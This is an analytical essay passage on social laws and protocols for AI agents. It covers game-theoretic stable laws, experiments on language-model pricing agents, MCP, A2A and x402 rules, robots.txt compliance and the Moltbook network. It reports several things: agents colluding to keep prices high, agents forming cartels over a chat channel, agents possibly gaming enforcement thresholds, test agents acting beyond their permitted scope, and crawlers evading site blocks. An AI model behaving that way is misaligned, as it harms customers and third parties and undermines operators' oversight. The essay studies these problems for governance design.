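Researchers could test how much of this matters by writing a law for one generation of models and keeping it unchanged for the next few. On a shared platform, they would measure the current agents and publish every assumption about the agents' abilities in the law's proof, such as a maximum speed, a minimum accuracy in recognising private data, or an inability to reach certain files. They would then replace the agents with each new release and record every case in which the guarantee failed. On a second platform, they would run a cautious law with strict limits designed for a wide range of abilities, and compare completed tasks to measure how much those limits reduce the agents' output.

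The causes of the failures would matter more than their number. If nearly all failures came from abilities on the published list, designers could rely on retesting those abilities with every release and repeating the proof. If many came from unlisted abilities, retesting would miss them, and designers would need limits that hold whatever the agent can do. The experiment need not take long, since OpenAI went from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6.2 Astra between June and November 2026.

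## Whether agents that reason strategically keep to the law

An agent that is able to keep a law may still break it if it gains by doing so, for example by paying a refund to a friend's card against its instructions. It may also obey every rule and still bring about the outcome that the designer wanted to prevent. If the agents of ten competing sellers all hold their prices high, customers are worse off, even though each agent may have obeyed every rule on the platform. These two problems need different remedies, and the evidence about them differs too.

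### A law that no agent gains by breaking

*A Truthful Multiunit Profit-Optimal Mechanism for Synthesizing Social Laws* (Wu, Huang and Wang, 2026) describes unconditional obedience as a basic assumption of research on social laws since Shoham and Tennenholtz. The assumption is reasonable when one designer controls every agent. *On stable social laws and qualitative equilibria* (Tennenholtz, 1998) pointed out that when different designers build the agents, some laws may be irrational to follow.

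He therefore looked for laws that agents have no reason to break. In his model two agents meet and each picks a strategy, and each pair of strategies gives each agent a payoff. A law forbids some strategies to each agent, and the designer sets a minimum payoff *t*. The law is useful if each agent has a permitted strategy that earns it at least *t* whatever permitted strategy the other picks. A useful law is stable if it also meets two conditions:

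- While the other agent obeys, no forbidden strategy guarantees an agent more than its best permitted strategy does.
- All of an agent's permitted strategies guarantee it the same payoff. Otherwise the agent would have no reason to use the worse ones.

The agents in this model judge a strategy by the lowest payoff it could bring. Tennenholtz thinks this suits agents that work under contract, because a contractor promises only what it is sure to deliver.

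Suppose two agents query the same outside service, which fails if both send requests in the same minute. Each can use the even minutes or the odd ones. The first number in each cell is agent 1's payoff and the second is agent 2's.

| | Agent 2 uses even minutes | Agent 2 uses odd minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 uses even minutes | 0, 0 | 3, 3 |
| Agent 1 uses odd minutes | 3, 3 | 0, 0 |

Without a law, neither agent can guarantee itself more than 0. A law that gives agent 1 the even minutes and agent 2 the odd ones guarantees each of them 3. An agent that breaks the law while the other obeys gets 0, so the law is stable and the platform doesn't need to police it.

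Now suppose the agents choose how fast to send requests. The service copes with one fast sender but fails if there are two.

| | Agent 2 sends slowly | Agent 2 sends fast |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 sends slowly | 3, 3 | 1, 5 |
| Agent 1 sends fast | 5, 1 | 0, 0 |

A law that forbids fast sending prevents the failure and guarantees each agent a payoff of 3, but it is not stable. Either agent can earn 5 by sending fast while the other obeys, and if both try it, the service fails. A law that lets agent 1 send only fast and agent 2 only slowly is stable, but it guarantees agent 2 only 1. Agent 1 would drop from 5 to 3 by slowing down, and agent 2 from 1 to 0 by speeding up. No stable law guarantees each agent 3.

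Tennenholtz proves that some games have no stable law for any value of *t*. He also proves that a law that leaves agents a choice can be stable in a game where no fixed instruction is. The table gives one agent's payoffs in a game that follows his pattern. The game is symmetric, and an agent earns 0 whenever the other plays C or D.

| The agent's choice | The other chooses A | The other chooses B | Worst case |
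|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| D | 2 | 0 | 0 |

If the designer instructs the other agent to choose A, this agent can earn 2 from D, and if the instruction is B, it can earn 2 from C. But if the law only forbids C and D, the other agent may choose either A or B, so both C and D risk a payoff of 0.

The result depends on agents caring about the worst case. An agent that maximises its average payoff, and thinks the other will choose B six times out of ten, expects 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 from C and would break the law. Agents that run on the same language model may be able to predict one another this well.

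### Payoffs the designer cannot see

To find a stable law, the designer needs both agents' payoffs for every pair of strategies, and even with that information the problem is NP-complete. Small errors in the payoffs can also change whether a law is stable. In the game of fast and slow senders, the law against fast sending would be stable if a lone fast sender got a payoff of 2 instead of 5. On an open platform, that payoff depends on the business of the agent's owner, who has no duty to disclose the payoff and may change the agent's goal the next day.

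Wu and colleagues deal with private payoffs by having the designer buy restrictions in an auction. Each agent reports how much it loses for each action the law forbids. The designer then selects a law and pays the agents under a rule that ensures no agent gains by misreporting its loss. The designer does not need to know each agent's loss, but must still know how likely each possible loss is. The method also assumes that an agent loses the same amount from each forbidden action and that the designer has a list of the actions. The model then deletes the forbidden actions, so an agent cannot take the money and disobey.

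Penalties like those in Brafman and Tennenholtz's warehouse can also deter violations, but the platform then has to know roughly how much an agent gains by breaking the law. A lone fast sender gains 2, so if the platform catches half of all violations, the penalty must be at least 4.

### Rules that it pays to break

Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026), in *Institutional AI*, tested whether language-model agents obey a written prohibition in a Cournot market, where firms decide how much to produce and prices fall as total output rises. Two firms sell the same two products. In an earlier study that the researchers set out to replicate, language-model agents soon divided such a market, although they could not message each other. Each firm concentrated on one product and left the other to its rival, so each product had close to a single seller.

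The team ran the market under three sets of rules, 90 times each:

- **No rule.** The agents simply try to maximise profit.
- **Written prohibition.** Each agent's prompt also contains a text that forbids market division and other collusion, in which sellers jointly keep profits above the level that competition would allow.
- **Enforced rules.** A program watches the firms' published quantities and market shares. It issues a warning, then fines of 35, 75 or 100 per cent of the round's profit, and finally a temporary suspension. Firms that return to competition can earn credits that reduce their penalties.

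They graded each run for collusion from 0 (no evidence) to 4 (severe), based on how much more the firms specialised and how much more concentrated each product's market was than if the firms had competed independently.

| | No rule | Written prohibition | Enforced rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs with severe collusion | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |
| Runs with strong or severe collusion | 71.1% | 68.9% | 24.4% |
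| Average grade, all runs | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Average grade, two GPT-5 Mini agents | 2.93 | 3.60 | 2.07 |
| Average grade, two Grok-4 Fast agents | 3.20 | 2.40 | 1.53 |
| Average grade, two Gemini 2.5 Flash agents | 2.80 | 2.73 | 1.93 |

Overall, the written prohibition made almost no difference. It seems to have helped with Grok-4 Fast and made GPT-5 Mini worse, though each average covers only 15 runs. Pairs of different models colluded about as much as pairs of the same model.

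The prohibition's failure does not clearly show that the agents defied it. They never agreed to anything, and an agent that makes more of its most profitable product may not recognise this as market division. A prohibition of this kind, like an instruction to respect privacy, is weak because the agent has to work out which of its actions the words cover.

Enforcement succeeded, but the threat alone was not enough, as it would have been for the calculating designers in Brafman and Tennenholtz's warehouse. The program issued 427 fines and 303 warnings, and 81 of the 90 runs had at least one enforcement action. It monitored specialisation and concentration, the same measures that determine the grade, so a firm that learned to stay just under the program's thresholds would receive a better grade whether or not customers benefited. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues acknowledge that fixed thresholds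 may lead to such gaming. Suspending one firm in a two-firm market also has a drawback, because it leaves the other as the only seller.

Garra (2026), in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, found a larger effect from words alone. Two agents running on DeepSeek-V3.1, told to maximise long-run profit, set prices for similar products over 300 periods. Garra measured prices over the last 50 periods on a scale where 0 is the competitive price, at which neither seller could gain by changing its price alone, and 1 is the price a monopolist owning both firms would choose.

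| Intervention | Average price | Position on the scale | Runs above the competitive price |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.73 | 0.57 | 7 of 7 |
| Prompt warns that the market is monitored | 1.58 | 0.24 | 6 of 7 |
| Hidden deductions from profit | 1.51 | 0.08 | 3 of 7 |

In the last row, a simulated regulator reduced a firm's profit by the probability of detection multiplied by its accumulated overcharges. Garra did not tell the agents about this, and a search of their written plans found no clear sign that they had noticed a regulator. Their prices still fell to near the competitive level. This fits the earlier experiment, in which language-model merchants changed their claims after losing sales but not after reading the rule.

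These figures are tentative because they come from a single model and seven runs for each intervention. The regulator also had information that a real one might lack. It calculated overcharges from the competitive price, which Garra could work out only because he knew the simulated market's demand and costs.

Neither experiment tests whether stronger models break rules more often, since neither compares successive generations under the same rule. In OpenAI's test of authorised targets, the newer GPT-6 Astra did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol. But in 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that agents under test had acted on outside systems beyond the permitted scope. A designer therefore can't assume that more capable agents will be more or less obedient.

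### High prices without an agreement

Lawful harm has a longer experimental record. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had pairs of language-model agents set prices. The agents saw past prices and their own sales but could not otherwise communicate, and nobody told them to cooperate. They quickly reached prices above the competitive level. When the instructions repeated the goal of long-run profit, their profits came close to a monopolist's. Prices were lower, but still above the competitive level, when the instructions mentioned that cutting prices can increase sales.

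The agents set high prices partly because they tried to avoid price wars. To test this, Fish and colleagues reset a simulation to an earlier point and replaced an agent's notes with notes about avoiding a price war, taken from another run. The agent then set substantially higher prices. The August 2026 version of the paper reports that the main results also hold with GPT-5.2 at high reasoning effort.

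In the market described in Lee (2026), *Who Leads and Who Collects*, four firms each earn 0.20 per period at the monopoly price of 2.05. A firm that cuts its price to 1.50 while the others hold theirs earns 0.34, so an agreement to keep prices high would not be stable in a single encounter. But if the others respond by competing, each firm's profit falls to 0.08. The firm that cut its price gains 0.14 once and then loses 0.12 in each period of competition, so two such periods make the cut unprofitable. Repeated interaction can therefore sustain conduct that harms customers, just as it can sustain obedience to a good law.

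Lee ran this market with the cheapest models from four providers, with reasoning at the lowest setting. When all four firms used Claude Haiku 4.5, they captured 79 per cent of the extra profit available to a monopoly. The figure was 72 per cent for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, 24 per cent for a DeepSeek model and zero for GPT-5 Nano. The GPT-5 Nano firms captured none because their prices drifted above the monopoly level, where firms lose too many customers, not because they competed.

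Mixing models didn't reliably lower prices. Lee found that markets that included Gemini were more collusive than single-model markets of the same models, while those with Claude were less collusive. Only the market with one firm per model was significantly less collusive than the average single-model market. Gemini opened at the highest price, but the Claude and DeepSeek firms priced a few cents below it and earned more, so a regulator that penalised the firm that raised prices would miss the firms that gained most.

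Garra's replication of the 2024 experiment found weaker collusion with DeepSeek-V3.1. With the instruction that mentions cutting prices, the average price was slightly below the competitive level even without a regulator. So language-model agents do not always set high prices.

They also depend on what an agent sees. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026) studies a market for identical products, in which every buyer goes to the cheapest seller. Most conventional learning programs end up pricing near cost there. Language-model agents that set a price every period and saw the full history of their rivals' prices kept prices so high that consumers received 15 per cent of the total benefit from trade. Consumers received 95 per cent when the agents saw only summaries of their own results and revised their pricing every 25 or 50 periods.

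To find the cause of the high prices, Bichler and colleagues changed one feature at a time in a market for similar but not identical products. Prices stayed at about the monopoly level when agents gave several possible prices with a probability for each, instead of one price. Hiding rivals' prices or summarising the history roughly halved the excess over the competitive price.

All of these are simulations. Lee cites a 2024 study of German petrol stations by Assad and others, in which margins rose after both firms in a local market adopted pricing software, but not when only one did. The software was not built on language models, but the study suggests that the effect can occur outside the laboratory.

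### What built-in restrictions leave

Designers who favour built-in restrictions can reply that their rules do not depend on an agent's willingness to obey. The Cournot experiment supports them. The simulation enforced a maximum capacity for each firm, so no firm could exceed it, but the same firms routinely divided the market despite a written prohibition.

Some forms of collusion could be handled the same way. *Emergent price fixing by LLM auction agents*, a post on LessWrong, describes a simulated auction in which models from every major developer used an optional chat channel to form cartels, although no prompt suggested it. One agent proposed that the sellers "set all asks at 63 next cycle". A platform could remove the channel, but Fish and colleagues' agents reached high prices without one.

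Hiding rivals' prices goes further, since it removes the information that agents use to coordinate. It worked when it applied to every seller. In one of Bichler and colleagues' mixed markets, however, only one of the two agents could see its rival's price. That agent kept returning to high prices, and the other learned from its own sales that high prices were profitable. Prices averaged 0.26, compared with 0.36 when both agents could see them, but a competitive price would have been no higher than about 0.13. This was a single run, so the size of the effect is uncertain. The restriction is also hard to impose on an ordinary shop, whose customers need to see its prices.

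A platform could instead forbid high prices directly. In the 1995 form, the law would contain the constraint

(charge *p*, *p* > *c* + *m*),

where *c* is the seller's cost and *m* the largest permitted margin. In Lee's market, with a cost of 1 and a competitive price of 1.33, a margin of 0.50 would keep every price at or below 1.50. But the platform has to know the cost. If it wrongly assumed a cost of 1 for a seller whose real cost was 1.60, every lawful sale would make a loss. Sellers might also treat the cap as a convenient price for all of them to charge.

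A built-in restriction can remove options but can't make agents use the ones that remain. Competition requires at least one seller to choose a lower price, and the designer could force that choice only by dictating prices, which is the fully centralised end of Shoham and Tennenholtz's scale. A boundary check also can't recognise the harm in a single tool call, because a price of 2.05 may come from coordination or from high costs.

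Garra added a seller that the platform controls, which drew a random price each period, centred on the competitive price for two firms. The agents' average price fell to 1.33, below the benchmark of 1.38 for this larger market, and no run ended above that benchmark. This resembles the warehouse designer's use of robots under his own control, and it works without the other agents' cooperation. However, the platform must run a real business with goods to sell, and Garra notes that prices below the competitive benchmark may mean the other sellers are under too much pressure.

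These harms arise from separate agents' lawful choices, so a platform has to monitor outcomes across agents. Bichler and colleagues conclude that regulators need records of individual transactions and their prices, because the same average price can result from steady high prices or from repeated undercutting.

### An experiment that could separate the two

An experiment could measure disobedience and lawful harm separately in one simulated market. The researchers would give the agents a rule in their instructions and vary the profit from breaking it, from nothing to a large sum. They would then show the same model a record of each action, without the incentive, and ask whether the action broke the rule. Violations that the model recognises would count as disobedience, and the rest as failures of understanding. The researchers would repeat the test on each new generation of models with the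 same rule and the same sums.

If recognised violations became more frequent as the profit rose, operators could not rely on stated rules where breaking them is profitable. If they stayed rare at every level of profit and in every generation, operators would have reason to rely on stated rules for more. The researchers would have to look for signs that the models knew they were being tested, since a model might obey only because it expected an audit.

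To measure lawful harm, the researchers would repeat the runs with the rule built in, so that no agent could break it, and compare prices with the competitive level. Any remaining gap would be harm by lawful means. The researchers should measure harm by what customers pay. The enforcement program should not use that measure to detect violations, or agents could improve the score without helping customers. The runs should also include sellers that enter and leave and that differ in their models and information, because the results from fixed pairs of identical agents did not carry over reliably to mixed markets.

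## What rules in agent protocols show

The sellers in those simulated markets followed rules that researchers wrote for one experiment. Agents in everyday use also work under rules fixed before they run, in the protocols they use to reach tools, other agents and sellers. A protocol is a published standard for how agents, tools and services exchange messages. Its designers write it for agents they will never see and can't list those agents' messages or programs, so it is the closest thing in use to a design-time law for open-ended agents.

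### Calling a tool

The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic released in November 2024, connects agents to tools. The Model Context Protocol (2026) project reports close to half a billion downloads a month of its main software kits, though downloads are a poor guide to the number of agents in use. A server offers the tools, and a client, the part of the agent's software that handles the connection, talks to the server. The current rules date from July 2026. Under the Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), a call runs as follows:

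1. The client requests the server's list of tools. Each entry has a name, a description in plain language and a formal specification of the arguments the tool accepts.
2. The language model reads the list, picks a tool and supplies the arguments.
3. The client sends the call to the server.
4. The server runs the tool and returns the result, requests more information, or returns an error.
5. The client passes the answer to the model.

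A server may also demand proof of permission. Under the Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), it answers a request that lacks a valid token, a string of characters that proves permission, with a refusal. The client then finds the right login service, the user approves the access in a browser, and the client receives a token that works only for that server. Each token has scopes, such as permission to read files but not to change them. If a call needs a scope that the token lacks, the server refuses it. In the 1995 form, that is the constraint

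(call *w*, *the token lacks the scope for w*).

The server can enforce this constraint either by leaving *w* off the list it sends to that caller, which is a built-in restriction, or by refusing the call when it arrives, which is a boundary check.

An MCP refusal is designed to help the agent continue. The server should name the missing scope, and a client that acts for a user should then try to obtain it. Clients should also pass a tool's error messages to the model so it can correct the call and try again. This helps an agent that entered a past date, but it can also help an agent that wants to pay $160 get around a limit of $100 per payment.

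Other requirements depend on the good faith of developers. Servers must control access, check their inputs and limit the rate of calls, but a client cannot verify from the exchange that they do. A person should always be able to deny a tool call, but this is only a recommendation. In an overview published before the July revision, the Model Context Protocol project went further, saying that hosts, the applications that run the agents, "must" obtain the user's consent before they invoke any tool. But the word is in lower case, and by the specification's convention only words in capitals carry their formal meaning. The project also acknowledged in the overview that MCP "cannot enforce these security principles at the protocol level".

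The July revision does let a server pause a call until the user confirms it, much as the shop's refund policy could return *ask*. An executive at Supabase, a database company, welcomed this as a way to confirm a query that would delete data. But the answer reaches the server through the client, so the server cannot verify that a person gave it.

The same revision makes rules about an agent's history harder to apply. It abolished sessions, so each request now stands alone. A server that needs to remember the contents of a shopping basket, for example, gives the model a basket number, which the model sends back with each later call. If the server also kept a spending limit under that number, the agent could escape the limit by opening a second basket, so the server has to attach the limit to the user's credentials instead. A server also may not shorten its list of tools because of an earlier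 request on the same connection. If an agent has read a private file, the server can't remove the public-posting tool from the list and has to refuse the post itself. SecurityWeek's *New Enterprise-Ready MCP Specification Brings New Security Challenges* describes the revision as shifting critical security duties from the protocol to developers and platform operators.

### Giving work to another agent

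Google released the Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) in April 2025 for agents that belong to different organisations. The Agentic AI Foundation lists four things that it standardises. An Agent Card is a file that describes an agent, its skills, its address and how to log in to it. A task is a unit of work, a message carries text or data, and an artifact is what the task produces. Guirao Aguilera, Misra and López-Morales (2026), in *We Have All the Cards*, describe an exchange in five steps:

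1. A user gives a task to an agent, along with the addresses of one or more other agents that might do it.
2. The agent requests their Agent Cards.
3. It receives the cards and places their text in its model's prompt.
4. The model decides whether to use one of the advertised agents.
5. The chosen agent does the work and returns the result.

Either agent can decline. The first can ignore a card or cancel a task. The second can end a task as "rejected", which is a final state in Google Cloud's *Package lf.a2a.v1*. It can also mark a task as waiting for authentication, a state the Agentic AI Foundation lists as an addition in version 1.0.

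The Agent Card is the weak point, because its text influences the choice and nobody has to verify it. Eight of its 14 fields are compulsory, but the fields for login methods and for a signature, a cryptographic proof of who published the card, are optional. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) points out that this assurance exists only where agents choose to sign. Even a valid signature proves only who published the card. A company can sign a card that claims skills its agent lacks, and Guirao Aguilera and colleagues note that the claim will reach the other agent's model with its signature intact.

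The first agent can't inspect the work either. The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* lets agents collaborate without sharing their internal thoughts, plans or tools. An agent that receives a customer's address to arrange a delivery could also add it to a marketing list, and the task would still end as "completed".

In the 1995 model, the transition function has to give the possible results of sending a message. A2A fixes the message's envelope but leaves its content in ordinary language, and the result is whatever the receiving agent decides to do. Bădică and colleagues observe that formal agent languages were meant to avoid misunderstandings, and that natural language brings the ambiguity back.

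### Paying

Payment is easier to pin down, because an amount and a recipient are data that a program can check. In x402, which the cryptocurrency company Coinbase introduced in 2025, an agent buys access to a web page or an online service:

1. The agent requests the page.
2. The server replies with the web's standard code 402, "Payment Required", and states the price, the currency and the account to pay.
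3. The agent's software signs an authorisation for the payment.
4. The agent repeats the request with the signed authorisation attached.
5. The server verifies the signature and the funds, directly or through an intermediary, collects the money and returns the page.

The agent can decline the price, and the server can withhold the page. In the basic form of the protocol, the signature covers the amount, the recipient and a time limit, so a seller cannot collect more than the agent signed for, however capable either agent is. But the protocol doesn't check whether the page was worth having or whether the agent's user wanted it. An agent deceived by a planted instruction can still sign a valid payment. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, announced in September 2025, addresses the question of what the user wanted by having the user sign a mandate, which can set conditions such as a maximum price.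 This gives the seller evidence of what the user authorised. The user still has to foresee which conditions matter, as the shop did with its refund rule.

### The protocols against the 1995 definition

| | Who is bound | What it restricts | Built in, checked or only stated | Proof that agents can still reach their goals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1995 social law | every agent in the system | actions, in specified states | built into the description of the actions | yes, for a useful law |
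| MCP | clients and servers that adopt it | the form of a call, and access to tools if the server limits it | form checked, permission checked where the server demands a token, human approval only stated | no |
| A2A | agents whose owners adopt it | the form of cards, messages and tasks | form checked, credentials checked where the receiver demands them, truth of the card unchecked | no |
| x402 | buyers and sellers that adopt it | the amount, recipient and timing of a payment | payment checked, quality of the goods unchecked | no |

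The protocols work well where they restrict the form of messages. In an MCP agent, the model picks a tool and its arguments, and ordinary software turns these into a correctly formatted request. The format rule is therefore built into the program, as the keep-right rule was in the Stanford robots' code. It works for weak, strong or malicious agents, without anyone having to measure their abilities first.

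The protocols differ most from a useful law in the last column. A general protocol can't supply the focal states and the results of actions that such a proof needs, because each server's owner decides what its tools do and may add or remove tools while agents are running. The A2A project publishes a kit for integration testing, but showing that two programs can exchange messages doesn't show that their owners will get what they want.

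Lee, Bu and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies*, think a population of agents becomes a society only if it has, among other things, rules that settle which actions are permitted, what information is visible, how to adjudicate conflicts and what follows from a violation. The protocols cover parts of the first two, but for conflicts and violations they provide little beyond the refusal of a request. If an agent takes a payment and returns rubbish, A2A and x402 provide no way to adjudicate the dispute, and *Law at the Speed of AI* notes that A2A leaves the legal relationship between the organisations outside the protocol.

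### How many servers demand permission

In *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured how many MCP servers use the authorisation rules. Starting from two search engines that index devices and services on the internet, they contacted 28,715 candidate addresses and confirmed 7,973 live servers. Of these, 40.55 per cent let anyone use their tools. Another 30.45 per cent used OAuth, the login standard that MCP's authorisation rules are based on, and 29 per cent relied on a fixed key or token.

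In *Exposed by Design*, Padilla (2026) found that 380 of the 414 servers he tested in July 2026 (91.8 per cent) lacked OAuth, compared with 69.55 per cent in Zhou and colleagues' survey. Some of the 380 may have used keys or tokens instead, so they were not necessarily all open to everyone. Selection may explain part of the gap, because servers that refuse unknown users are harder to test.

An open server does not necessarily break any rule, since authorisation is optional in MCP. A public weather service, for example, does not need a login. When Zhou and colleagues examined a random sample of the open servers, most were tests or demonstrations. But one was a company's internal customer database, left unprotected by mistake, with more than 5,000 records of names, addresses and telephone numbers. The researchers discovered this breach of the requirement that servers control access properly,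 which nothing in the protocol had detected.

Servers that did use OAuth often used it badly. Zhou and colleagues tested 119 of them and found at least one flaw in each, 325 in total. The 119 are not a fair sample of the 2,428 servers with OAuth, because the team tested only those where a client could register itself automatically and had to drop many for practical reasons, such as strict company access controls. Automatic registration was the most common source of trouble, with flaws in 96.6 per cent of the servers tested. The July revision deprecates that method in favour of another, but the old one still works so that existing software can use it. Designers who change a protocol can't change the programs that other people have already built on it, whereas the designers of the Stanford robots could at least gather the programmers in one building.

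The evidence on A2A concerns adoption. Guirao Aguilera and colleagues probed 36.1 million internet domains and found 310 public Agent Cards, about one for every 116,000 domains. The count understates the protocol's use because companies can also exchange cards privately, but few agents on the open web yet use it to offer their services to the public.

### Robots.txt

Robots.txt offers a much longer record of voluntary compliance. In 1994, a year before Shoham and Tennenholtz published their traffic laws, the software developer Martijn Koster proposed that every website could post a file naming the pages that automated visitors should stay away from. The file can address all such visitors or particular ones by name. In the 1995 form, each entry is the constraint

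(fetch *p*, *the site's file disallows p for this visitor*).

A program can quickly check whether robots.txt forbids a page, so the file fits the formal definition better than any instruction to respect privacy. But it is only a stated rule. If a crawler, a program that collects web pages automatically, requests a forbidden page, the site will deliver it unless the owner has installed something else to prevent that. Under the internet standard that codified the file in 2022, its rules are not a form of access authorisation.

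Kim, Bock and colleagues (2025), in *Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives*, tested compliance on their own institution's websites. Over 40 days, they changed the robots.txt file several times and tracked 130 bots that identified themselves. Bots complied less often when the rules were stricter, and some kinds, including AI search crawlers, rarely checked the file.

TollBit, a company that helps publishers charge bots for access, found that the share of AI bots' requests ignoring robots.txt on its clients' sites rose from about 3 per cent in the last quarter of 2024 to about 13 per cent in the second quarter of 2025. TollBit gains if publishers lose faith in robots.txt, and its counts miss bots that pose as ordinary visitors. The data end in mid-2025, so they may be a poor guide to the agents of late 2026. Most of the recorded requests complied, but a growing minority did not.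 That level of compliance is acceptable for a rule against wasting a server's time but too low for one that protects secrets.

People also dispute which programs robots.txt binds. Google says its programs generally ignore the file when they fetch a page at a user's request. That is defensible, since a person who opened the page in a browser would not consult the file either. But an agent that researches a question for one user may open hundreds of pages, more like a crawler than a person. The 1994 protocol was designed for a web visited by crawlers and people, and language-model agents partly resemble both.

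### A social network for agents

Moltbook, which opened in January 2026, is a social network where AI agents post, comment and vote, and people are only supposed to watch. Agents learn how to use it from a published file of instructions. In the early version of that file, an agent could post only once every 30 minutes, a limit that the site's software enforced. The file also advised agents to follow few others, and only after reading several of their posts, but this rule relied on the agent's judgment and an agent could ignore it.

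The limit on posts applies to each agent, and one person can register many. The security company Wiz discovered in early 2026 that Moltbook had left its database exposed, and reported that about 1.5 million registered agents belonged to some 17,000 people, or roughly 88 each. An owner of 88 agents could post 88 times every half hour without breaking the limit. The exposed data also included agents' login credentials, so an outsider could have posted as somebody else's agent.

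Studies of the platform disagree with early press reports of agents founding religions and plotting against humans. The software behind most of the agents wakes them at regular intervals, so posts at irregular times suggest that a person has stepped in. Ning Li (2026) used this pattern in *The Moltbook Illusion* and found that none of the posts that attracted worldwide attention came from an account that was clearly acting by itself. Li also found that four accounts wrote about a third of all comments until the platform intervened and their share fell sharply.

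Lee and colleagues value Moltbook as a large test bed, but think that its public posts alone can't show how far the agents decide for themselves or what goals their owners have given them. This seriously limits what anyone can learn from Moltbook about whether agents obey rules. A spam post, for example, might come from an agent that ignored its instructions or from one that followed its owner's exactly.

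Another study bears on the proposal that agents should learn norms from the groups they join. Ming Li, Xirui Li and Tianyi Zhou (2026), in *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*, found that Moltbook's agents hardly adapted to one another. Agents kept their own habits whatever responses they received, and no lasting leaders or shared conventions appeared, so putting a great many agents in one place evidently did not produce common norms by itself. This study and Ning Li's cover only the platform's first weeks, however, and agents with better memories might behave differently.

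### What a protocol leaves out

Protocols govern the form of messages much more than their purpose. Suppose the agents of two competing sellers use A2A to agree on a price of 2.05. Each has a signed card and valid credentials, the messages are correctly formatted, and the task ends as "completed". The agents have followed every rule of the protocol, and customers pay more. Email could carry the same agreement, and nobody blames email standards for that. The mistake would be to treat a protocol as a law that governs conduct.

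Adopting a protocol is also voluntary, whereas a social law in the 1995 sense applies to every robot in the environment. An MCP server can refuse an agent that connects through MCP, but the same agent may be able to reach the service through a command line or a browser. OpenAI and Anthropic have disclosed that agents under test acted on outside systems beyond their permitted scope. The owners of those systems had not agreed to any protocol with the agents. An operator can block such routes for its own agents by adding checks around their tools, but a protocol's designers cannot do this for agents in general.

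### Whether refusal is enough

A server's owner could argue that protocols are right not to regulate agents' purposes, and that each party should protect itself, as long as servers can reject requests. A bank does not need its customers' agents to be honest, or even to have read its rules, because it checks each request and rejects the bad ones. It knows its own accounts better than any protocol designer does and has every reason to protect them. It can also change its policy overnight, without waiting for anybody to agree on a new standard.

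This argument is largely convincing for harm to the party that refuses, and the payment signatures in x402 are a good example. The surveys show that in practice many owners control access badly or not at all, but an owner who learns of the mistake can fix it alone.

Recognising the visitor is harder. In August 2025 Cloudflare, a company that delivers and protects websites, reported that it had set up new websites that barred all bots, then asked the AI search service Perplexity about them and received detailed answers. According to Cloudflare, when sites blocked Perplexity's declared crawlers, Perplexity switched to undeclared ones that looked like an ordinary browser. Perplexity disputed the account. Whoever was right, a site that blocks bots by name can block only those that identify themselves. Requiring a login solves this but also shuts out honest visitors who have no account, and on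 a platform like Moltbook one owner can still hold dozens of accounts.

Refusal also protects only the party that refuses. In the price agreement between two sellers, neither agent has a reason to reject the other's message, and the customers it harms are not part of the exchange. The same is true when two agents trade a third person's private data. Someone outside the exchange has to object, so monitoring is still needed.

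Finally, refusals can't make agents' plans compatible. Suppose two agents must each update both a price list and a stock file, which are on different servers, and each server lets only one agent edit at a time. The first agent opens the price list, the second opens the stock file, and each then requests the file the other has open. Both servers refuse, as their rules require, and neither agent can finish unless one gives way.

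A social law solves this by requiring agents to always open the price list first. The second agent then waits without holding either file while the first finishes and closes both. Neither server can enforce this rule alone, because each has information only about its own file. Someone has to write the rule before the agents start, and the agents or the programs around them have to follow it.
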